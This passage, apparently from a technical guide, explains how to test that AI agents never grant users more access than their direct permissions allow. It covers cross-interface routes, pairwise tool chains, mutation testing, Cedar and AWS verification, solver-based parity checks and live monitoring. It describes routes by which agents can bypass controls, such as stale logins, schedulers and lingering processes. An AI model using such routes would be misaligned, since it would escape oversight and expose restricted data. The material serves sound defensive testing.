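Kolhe recommends working out this overlap before the agent retrieves anything, so the salaries never reach the model. Kolhe leads product strategy for Okta's AI agents business, which sells this kind of control. The article also presents four software vulnerabilities from 2025 as examples of the same pattern, but they fit it loosely. In three of them, data went to an attacker's server or domain, and the fourth let an attacker impersonate a user.

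The overlap can be very small. One contractor in a channel of 200 employees might leave the agent unable to answer most questions, so a company may prefer to have it reply to Dev privately. To test either design, the tester puts Dev and Ana in one channel, has Dev ask for a canary record that only he may read, and checks what Ana can see, including notifications and link previews. A person who joins later may also be able to read old messages, so the tester should add a new member and check what that person can see.

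### Another route to the same object

An agent with a shell, a browser or a tool that runs code can reach an object without using the tool that the tester checked. The salary tool may correctly deny Ana access while the agent's shell can read last night's database backup. The agent's browser might also open the payroll page in a session where an administrator is still logged in.

Another route can exist within a single API. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested a live memory service called MemClaw. The service kept different customers apart, but when an agent fetched a record by its identifier, it didn't apply the limits between groups and agents within one customer. The code identified the caller but didn't use that identity to enforce those limits. A tester who tried only the search function could have missed this flaw.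 The operator fixed it during the study.

In *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) look for routes by working backward from the place where an action takes effect. Their example system has 12 kinds of effect, such as deleting a document or granting access. An agent can request each one through a graphical interface, a command line, an API, a script or an MCP server, which gives 60 routes.

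They then compared how many of 1,732 scenarios different sets of checks would classify correctly:

| Checks in place | Correct |
|---|---|
| A guard on one interface | 33.3% |
| One policy shared by all interfaces | 83.1% |
| The full method | 100% |

The shared policy failed in 292 scenarios. In 96 of them, the agent obtained approval on one interface and tried to use that approval on another, where the defaults might differ. In another 96, something changed between approval and action. The other 100 combined a permitted read of confidential data with a permitted message to an outsider, which isn't excess access if the user may do both.

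Zhu and Wang built the scenarios along with the method, and the results come from a model system rather than a company's software. The perfect score shows that the method works as designed. It can't show that an inventory of routes is complete, and the guarantees apply only to routes in the inventory.

Testers can use logs to find routes that nobody listed. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) compared what a control had recorded with what was observed in the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system. They classified an action as checked if it passed through the control, bypassed if it took effect without doing so, and prevented if something else blocked it. They described 15 paths by which an agent can act and eight arrangements of controls, including one with no controls. By their analysis, five of the paths avoid every control placed outside the kernel. These include handing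 a job to a scheduler to run later and leaving a process running after the tool call has ended.

The experiments covered only four of the 15 paths, with 15 test actions. An agent's own permission system and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any policy check. These included writing files, starting processes and opening network connections. A control inside the kernel checked seven actions and missed eight, including all the tool calls, because it watched only certain kinds of event.

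Toyoda and colleagues caution that the control may still have made the wrong decision when a result is "checked". A "bypassed" result may also involve no excess access, since a database can refuse a call that avoided the gateway. To connect these results with parity, the tester can choose an object that Ana may not read and list every place that holds a copy, including backups, exports, caches and logs. The tester then tries to reach each copy as Ana through the shell, the browser and any other general-purpose tool. Afterwards, they compare the log of the system holding the object with the log of the enforcement point. Any read missing from the enforcement point's log came by an unchecked route.

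### How many combinations there are

With 12 tools, there are 12² = 144 ordered pairs and 12³ = 1,728 ordered triples, including those that repeat a tool. The order matters because searching for a file after saving it can give a different result from searching before.

Objects and users multiply these numbers. In the invented company, each of the 12 tools can act on any of 8 objects, which makes 96 possible calls. That gives 96² = 9,216 ordered pairs of calls, or 46,080 across five users. For triples, the total across five users is 4,423,680, which would take 51 days to test at one chain per second.

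*Pairwise coverage* is a common compromise. For chains of tools, it can mean that each tool is called directly after every tool, including itself, at least once. A chain of ten calls contains nine ordered pairs, so 16 well-chosen chains can cover all 144. Running them for each of the five users takes 80 chains, or 800 calls. If a fault occurs whenever one particular tool runs directly after another, at least one chain will trigger it. The tester still needs canary records and logs to notice the fault, and must repeat the rest of a chain if a call in the middle fails.

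The guarantee doesn't cover faults that depend on particular objects or arguments unless the chains happen to include them. It also doesn't cover faults that need two users. Each chain has only one user, so all 80 could pass while the document tool kept giving Ben's access to Cara. Testing every tool with every ordered pair of different users adds 12 × 5 × 4 = 240 short tests.

Testing tools in pairs can also miss a fault that takes three steps. Suppose Dev uses the export tool to save a salary report in a restricted folder. An indexing tool then copies the folder's contents into the search index without the folder's permissions, and Ana finds the report through search. A test of exporting and searching misses the fault because the report isn't in the index yet, and a test of indexing and searching misses it if the folder is empty.

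### Choosing longer chains

The tester can find such chains by drawing two diagrams. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two separate records, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where information came from and where it can go. In the information diagram, an arrow leads from one tool to another if the second can read something the first writes, perhaps through a folder, an index or the agent's memory. In the authority diagram, an arrow shows one agent or tool passing a token to another, or leaving a login that another can use.

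The chains most worth testing start at a restricted object and end somewhere a user with fewer rights can see. Suppose three of the 12 tools write to shared storage, four read from it and two post answers to a channel. That leaves 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 chains of three steps instead of 1,728. The tester puts a canary value in the data, then runs the writing step as Dev and the later steps as Ana. The test should also wait for any scheduled job in the chain, such as the nightly index.

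The diagrams show only the connections people know about. Ben's leftover login wouldn't have appeared in them, because no one intended the server to keep it. The pairwise and two-user tests are therefore still necessary, and any unexpected access they reveal should be added to the diagrams as a new arrow.

A language model can suggest further chains. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, built SafeAudit to measure how much existing safety tests for agents leave out. It uses a model to list realistic sequences of tool calls and then to write user requests that would lead to them. The researchers turned the cases in an existing test set into short safety rules, added the rules to the agent's instructions, and ran the new cases. If the agent still behaved unsafely in a new case, they counted that case as not covered by the old tests.

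Chen and colleagues report that three test sets missed more than 20 percent of unsafe behaviour across 12 environments. Listing sequences of tool calls before writing test cases also helped. In an email environment with GPT-4o-mini, 56.4 percent of SafeAudit's cases, which were written this way, remained unsafe, compared with 31.8 percent of cases that a model wrote without listing sequences first.

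That percentage depends on the agent as well as the tests. In the email environment, it was 9.8 percent for GPT-5 and 45 percent for Qwen3-32B with the same old test set. A model that follows the added rules more reliably makes the test set look more complete. SafeAudit also relies on another model to judge what is unsafe, and many of its cases involve mistakes within the user's own rights, such as sending a payment link from the wrong email. For a parity check, the tester can keep the generated sequences and use the direct path to decide which calls should succeed.

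As the researchers added more cases, the share of failures they found rose and then levelled off. This means the same generator had mostly stopped finding new kinds of failure. The researchers don't claim that the tests are complete, and a different generator or a tester who knows the company's systems might still find more.

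## How much a clean result proves, and how to keep it true

After the developers repair every known fault, the tester may rerun the paired tests and find no excess access. How much that proves depends on how the tester chose the attempts. Suppose a large company lists 200,000 combinations of user, action and object that the direct path refuses. The tester tries 300 of them, chosen at random, through the agent, and the agent path refuses them all for lack of permission.

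If a share *p* of the list gives excess access, the chance that 300 independent draws all miss it is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The limit is therefore about 1 percent, or 2,000 of the 200,000 combinations. It is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts, so a limit of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean attempts. If the tester finds one case among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent. Inconclusive attempts don't count toward the total.

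The limit applies only to the list the tester sampled from. The invented company tried all 480 pairs on its list, so it had no sampling error, but a tool missing from the list would still have gone untested. If the larger company's list leaves out the agent's shell, 300 clean attempts provide no evidence about the shell.

The limit also doesn't cover a deliberate attacker. Suppose 1,000 of the 200,000 combinations, or 0.5 percent, give excess access. Someone who tries 1,000 combinations at random has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one, and can then use it repeatedly. A real attacker would probably start with the tools most likely to be faulty and need far fewer attempts.

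Faults often cluster. Those 1,000 combinations might all belong to one small tool that never checks permissions. The tool would then fail every time, but the overall failure rate would be only 0.5 percent, and 300 random draws would have a 22 percent chance of missing it entirely. Clusters can also make the attempts less independent than they look. If the tester makes 30 calls in each of 10 server sessions, and a leftover login affects all the calls in a session or none, the test has only 10 independent results. The upper limit for the share of faulty sessions is then 26 percent.

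Reporting the results by tool and by type of user reveals how little evidence there is about each:

| How the tester divides 300 clean attempts | Attempts in each group | Upper limit for each group |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 300 | 1% |
| By tool (12 tools) | 25 | 11% |
| By tool and user type (12 tools, 5 types) | 5 | 45% |

A limit of 1 percent for each of the 12 tools takes about 3,600 attempts in total, which is practical if the tester calls the tools without the model. The tester should make extra attempts on tools that can move money or read salaries, because a leaked payroll file is more serious than a leaked lunch menu and the limit doesn't reflect that difference.

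### Planting faults to test the tests

The 1 percent limit holds only if the test detects every case of excess access it encounters. If it detects only half of them, the true limit is about 2 percent. Testers can find out how much a test misses by planting faults in a copy of the system and counting how many the test catches.

Researchers have done this with access policies since at least 2007 and call it *mutation testing*. They make many copies of a policy, called mutants, and put one mistake in each. A set of test requests "kills" a mutant if at least one request gets a different answer from the mutant than from the original.

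Martin and Xie, in *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, tried this on 11 policies, five of them from Fedora, a system for managing digital documents. They used 11 kinds of change, such as reversing a rule from "permit" to "deny" or making it apply to every request. They then compared three sets of test requests:

| Test requests | Rules exercised, on average | Mutants killed, on average |
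|---|---|---|
| 50 random requests per policy | 89% | 47% |
| The fewest of those that exercised the same rules | 89% | 38% |
| Requests that a tool generated to exercise each rule | 99% | 59% |

Even the requests that exercised nearly every rule missed about two in five mutants. Changes to how a policy settles conflicts between rules were the hardest to detect, and the tests caught fewer than 11 percent of them. For example, one Fedora policy has a rule that denies three named accounts access to a document, and a later rule that permits everyone. The policy applies the first rule that matches, so the three accounts stay out. Changing the policy so that any permit overrides a denial would let all three in without altering either rule.

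Some mutants survive because the change makes no difference to any decision. Xu, Shrestha and Shen (2020), in *Automated Strong Mutation Testing of XACML Policies*, exclude these "equivalent" mutants from the score:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{mutants that are not equivalent}}$$

They used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, to write a test for each mutant. Each test is a request that must reach the changed part of the policy, make that part give a different result, and change the final decision. If no request can do all three, the mutant is equivalent to the original policy. Someone testing an agent can apply the same conditions to a missing check in a record editor. The test call must reach the editor and name a record that the missing check would have refused, and no later check may refuse the call.

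The solver's tests killed every non-equivalent mutant in the experiments. The method was designed to do that, so the perfect score isn't evidence about other kinds of mistake. The best earlier method scored at least 97.7 percent on older policies, but only about 51 to 74 percent on four new ones. All the mutants it missed came from 4 of the 14 kinds of change, such as deleting a rule. A mutation score therefore depends heavily on which faults the tester plants, and the tester should report the score for each kind of fault.

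When testing an agent, the tester should plant faults in the tools, tokens and stored copies as well as in the policy. In an invented example, a colleague plants 20 faults, one at a time, and the tester runs the full set of paired tests after each.

| Planted fault | Planted | Caught | Why the test missed the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool drops the user's ID, so the service account's rights apply | 5 | 5 | |
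| The token's scope grows from "own pay" to "all salaries" | 4 | 3 | The salary service still checked the user's rights |
| The server keeps the previous user's login | 4 | 1 | The tester restarted the server between users |
| The tool checks only the first record in a list | 3 | 3 | |
| The search index keeps a right after someone revokes it | 4 | 0 | No test revoked a right |

The missed scope fault gave no user any extra access, so it counts as equivalent and is left out of the score, which is 12 out of 19, or 63 percent. The other seven misses have two causes, and the tester can address both by running some tests without a restart and adding a test that revokes a right.

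The improved tests may then catch all 19, but only because the tester designed them around those faults. The colleague should plant a new set without describing it to the tester. If the tests catch 8 of 10 new faults, the 95 percent lower limit on the catch rate is about 49 percent. That limit assumes the new faults are a random sample of what could go wrong, which they probably aren't, because people plant the faults they can think of.

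The tester should confirm that the test caught each planted fault for the right reason. Removing the user's ID, for example, may crash the tool, and the test would then report that the agent refuses actions the user is allowed to take. That result doesn't show that the test can detect excess access. After trying the last of the planted faults, the tester should rebuild the copy and run the tests again to make sure none of them remain.

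### How Amazon tested Cedar

Two projects at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, are useful precedents. Both tested the software that decides whether to allow a request. Amazon's own engineers wrote most of the published accounts.

Cedar is an open-source language for writing access policies. Its engine allows a request from an application if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers wrote the main parts twice, once as a short, readable model in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and once as production code in Rust. The Rust code is about ten times as long as the model.

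The developers proved properties of the model, for example that a request is always denied if any "forbid" rule applies. While working on the proofs, they found four bugs in the validator, which checks policies for errors before anyone uses them. One bug could make the validator run forever. Random testing had missed it because random inputs were extremely unlikely to trigger it.

A proof about the model doesn't cover the Rust code, so the developers generated millions of random policies and requests and compared the model's answers with the code's. They also tested properties of the Rust code directly, for instance that printing a policy and reading it back doesn't change it. These comparisons and property tests found 21 more bugs. In one, the Rust code accepted network addresses containing octal (base 8) numbers, while the model rejected them. In another, the model wrongly rejected a valid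 address. When a tester uses the direct path as the reference, the fault can likewise be in the reference.

Not all of the 21 bugs were security holes. Two, for example, dropped comments when tidying a policy's layout. The testing also missed at least nine bugs, which the paper lists with their causes. The most worrying was in the Rust code for the "in" operation, which tests whether a user belongs to a group. The random inputs never triggered that bug. Several others were in functions that no test called. The proofs established that the model has certain properties, and the random tests gave good but incomplete evidence that the production code matches the model. Neither could establish that a company using Cedar has written the right policy.

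### Replacing an engine that makes a billion decisions a second

The other project replaced the engine that authorizes about a billion requests a second to more than 200 AWS services. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues explain in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* that the old engine had become hard to change safely. Over four years, the team wrote a specification of the old engine's behaviour, built a new engine, and proved that the new code met the specification.

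The proof couldn't show that the specification described the old engine correctly. To check that, the team first compared an early version of the specification with the old engine on generated requests. Almost any random request would have been denied immediately, so the engineers wrote generators that produced policies and requests likely to match each other. The comparison exposed 13 differences.

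The team then used *shadow testing*, in which a new system processes real requests alongside the old one. The comparison began with 0.1 percent of requests in 2023 and grew to all of them as differences became rarer. The team found seven more mismatches, all caused by mistakes or gaps in the specification. For example, they had left milliseconds out of dates and times, thinking a worldwide system didn't need them. The old engine used milliseconds, so the two engines sometimes reached different decisions.

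The eighth version agreed with the old engine on about 10<sup>15</sup> production samples. AWS put the new engine into service in 2024, ran the old one as the shadow for another month, and found no differences.

At a billion requests a second, 10<sup>15</sup> requests is less than 12 days of traffic. The samples also weren't independent draws from all possible requests, since customers' programs presumably send many similar ones. The comparison is excellent evidence that the two engines agree on the requests customers normally make, but weaker evidence about requests that only an attacker would think of. It also treated the old engine's decisions as correct, so if the old engine wrongly allowed something, a new engine that did the same would have passed. This was the right comparison for AWS, which wanted to preserve existing behaviour.

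### Proving that one policy never permits more than another

Tests cover only the requests that someone tries, but a solver can cover every request that a policy language can express. To prove that the agent's policy never permits more than the direct policy, the tester asks the solver for a request that satisfies

$$\text{Agent} \,\land\, \neg\text{Direct}$$

A solver can search for a request that the agent's policy permits but the direct policy refuses. Any such request is an example of excess access. If the solver proves that none exists, the agent's policy grants no more access than the direct policy.

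Suppose each policy has two rules:

| | Direct policy | Agent policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | Permit payroll staff to read salary records | Permit payroll staff to read salary records |
| Rule 2 | Forbid reading an executive's record, unless the user is a director | Forbid reading an executive's record |

Let *pay* mean that the user works in payroll, *exec* that the record belongs to an executive, and *dir* that the user is a director. Then

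$$\text{Direct} = pay \land \neg(exec \land \neg dir), \qquad \text{Agent} = pay \land \neg exec$$

The agent policy allows a request only when *pay* is true and *exec* is false. The direct policy refuses a payroll user only when *exec* is true and *dir* is false. Because *exec* can't be both true and false for the same request, the agent policy never allows a request that the direct policy refuses. It does allow fewer requests, because a director in payroll can read an executive's record directly but not through the agent.

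Now suppose someone adds an exception to the agent's second rule, so that payroll staff can read an executive's record if they quote a support case number. With *case* for that condition, the agent policy becomes

$$\text{Agent}' = pay \land \neg(exec \land \neg case)$$

The solver would now find a case where a payroll clerk who isn't a director requests an executive's record and quotes a case number, and the agent policy allows the request but the direct policy refuses it. A tester could find this case by hand, because four yes-or-no conditions have only 16 combinations. Real policies also contain names, dates and nested groups, which make it impossible to try every case.

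*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes such a check for Cedar, along with checks for whether two policy sets are equivalent or overlap. Torlak proved that the method gives no false alarms and misses no counterexamples, provided the underlying solver is correct and the data is well formed. In a trial on eight example applications, the typical query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve, and the tool flagged possible mistakes in three of them. The production version is separate Rust code, which the developers test daily against the proved model with random inputs.

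AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* announced open-source tools for analysing Cedar policies. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) describes a check for AWS cloud permissions that can flag an update as more permissive than the previous version before anyone deploys it. If the previous version already allowed too much, an update that keeps the mistake will pass.

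A solver can check parity only if both policies are in a form it can read. If part of the direct policy exists only in a web page's code, someone must first write that part as rules, and the proof will depend on those rules matching the code.

### What the proof leaves out

A proof about two policies doesn't cover tool code that bypasses the check. The reporting tool might query the salary table without calling the policy engine, or call the engine and ignore the result. Paired tests and planted faults are the way to find such mistakes because they run the code.

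The data about users may also be wrong. If the staff directory still lists Dev in payroll after he has moved to sales, the engine will apply the correct rule to outdated data. Under Cedar's security guide, the application is responsible for verifying who the user is and for protecting the data behind each decision. The guide gives the example of a policy that names a user "alice". If Alice leaves and a new employee receives the same username, that employee gets any of Alice's access that nobody removed. The guide recommends permanent identifiers that are never reassigned.

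Missing data can be just as dangerous, because Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error. Suppose the "forbid" rule that protects executives' records reads a field named "executive", and an old record doesn't have that field. Cedar ignores the "forbid" rule, and the "permit" rule then lets payroll staff read the record. Cedar's validator can prevent this if the company supplies a description of its data and the records match it. The tester should include a few incomplete records to see whether they do.

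The proof also doesn't cover stale copies. A search index may return results without a policy engine check, and the engine may correctly apply its rules to an outdated copy of the staff directory. The tester therefore still needs the revocation test.

### Checking live calls

Even a thorough test describes the system only as it was that day. Shen (2023), in *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques*, points out that when a configuration grants too much access, the system behaves normally and nobody complains. Capital One took four months after the initial mistake to discover a breach that affected more than 100 million people.

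A company can adapt shadow testing to catch such mistakes while the agent is in use. For each live call, the monitoring software works through these steps:

1. Record the action, the object, the time, the account that made the call and whether the call took effect. Take the user's identity from the login session, not from an argument that the model filled in.
2. Look up the equivalent direct action in the approved baseline.
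3. Ask the policy engine whether the user could have performed that action at that moment.
4. If the call took effect and the engine's answer is "deny", log a disagreement and alert the owner of the data. If the engine returns an error or has no answer, count the call as unchecked.

The company can start by checking a small share of calls, as Amazon did, and increase the share once the false alarms are manageable. If the agent makes 20,000 calls a day and one in 1,000 raises a false alarm, someone has to investigate 20 false alarms a day. Grouping them by tool and rule helps, because one outdated baseline entry may cause most of them.

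This check misses whatever the policy engine misses, so the company should also repeat a small random sample of live reads through the real direct path, using test users with the same rights. Inferring the rules from past access logs would take less work, but Shen notes that this approach assumes most past access was correct. Under that assumption, a service account that has read every salary since it was created would look normal.

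Logging also doesn't stop the first leak. After a trial period, the company may decide to block calls when the engine returns "deny", at least for payments and salary records. The log should leave out the contents of the records, or it will become another copy that needs protecting.

Live checks cover only what people happen to request, so the company still needs to repeat the paired tests whenever something changes.

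| What changed | What to run again |
|---|---|
| A tool | All of its pairs, the tests with two users, and any chains that include it |
| A role or policy | The solver's comparison, the pairs for affected users, and the revocation test |
| The model | The tests in which the model chooses the calls, and a sample of pairs in case other software changed with it |
| A credential | The inventory entry, and all the pairs for every tool that can use the credential |

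An agent's access can change even when nobody changes the agent itself. For example, if a shared agent uses an HR analyst's login, promoting the analyst may expand the agent's access. The company's access team therefore needs to know which accounts the agents depend on, so that a change to any of them triggers the tests. Running all the tests regularly, perhaps monthly, can catch changes that nobody reported.

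### What a credible test report contains

A reader should be able to tell from the report what the tester tried, what the tester could have missed, and how long the result is likely to remain valid. The report should contain:

- **The system and the people.** The dates of the test, the versions of the model, tools and policies, and the names of those who ran the tests. It should state whether they also built the agent.
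- **The routes.** Every route from the agent to a system, with the account it uses and its effective permission. Routes that the tester didn't test belong here too, with the reason.
- **The baselines.** The direct action for each test, who approved it and when, and any later changes.
- **The sample.** The list from which the tester drew the attempts and the method of drawing them. It should also give the number of attempts that the direct path refused and the number that were inconclusive.
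- **The results.** Counts and upper limits for each tool and type of user. Tests with and without the model need separate tables.
- **Each case of excess access.** The shortest sequence that reproduces it, the log entries, how long the access lasted, and whether a repeat test passed after the repair.
- **The planted faults.** Who planted them, how many of each kind there were, how many the tests caught, and why they missed the others.
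- **Any proofs.** The two policies that the solver compared, and the assumptions about code and data that nobody proved.
- **The conditions for testing again.** The changes that make the result out of date, the date of the next full run, and the person responsible for it.

For the larger company, the main result might read: "On 14 October, we drew 3,600 refused actions at random, 300 for each of 12 tools. We found no excess access, which gives an upper limit of about 1 percent for each tool. We did not test the shell. The tests caught 8 of 10 faults that a colleague planted without telling us what they were."

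Before relying on the report, a reader can pick a few pairs at random, including one that passed, and ask someone outside the test team to repeat them from the written instructions. If that person can't reproduce a refusal, or can't find it in the enforcement point's log, the other clean results need checking.
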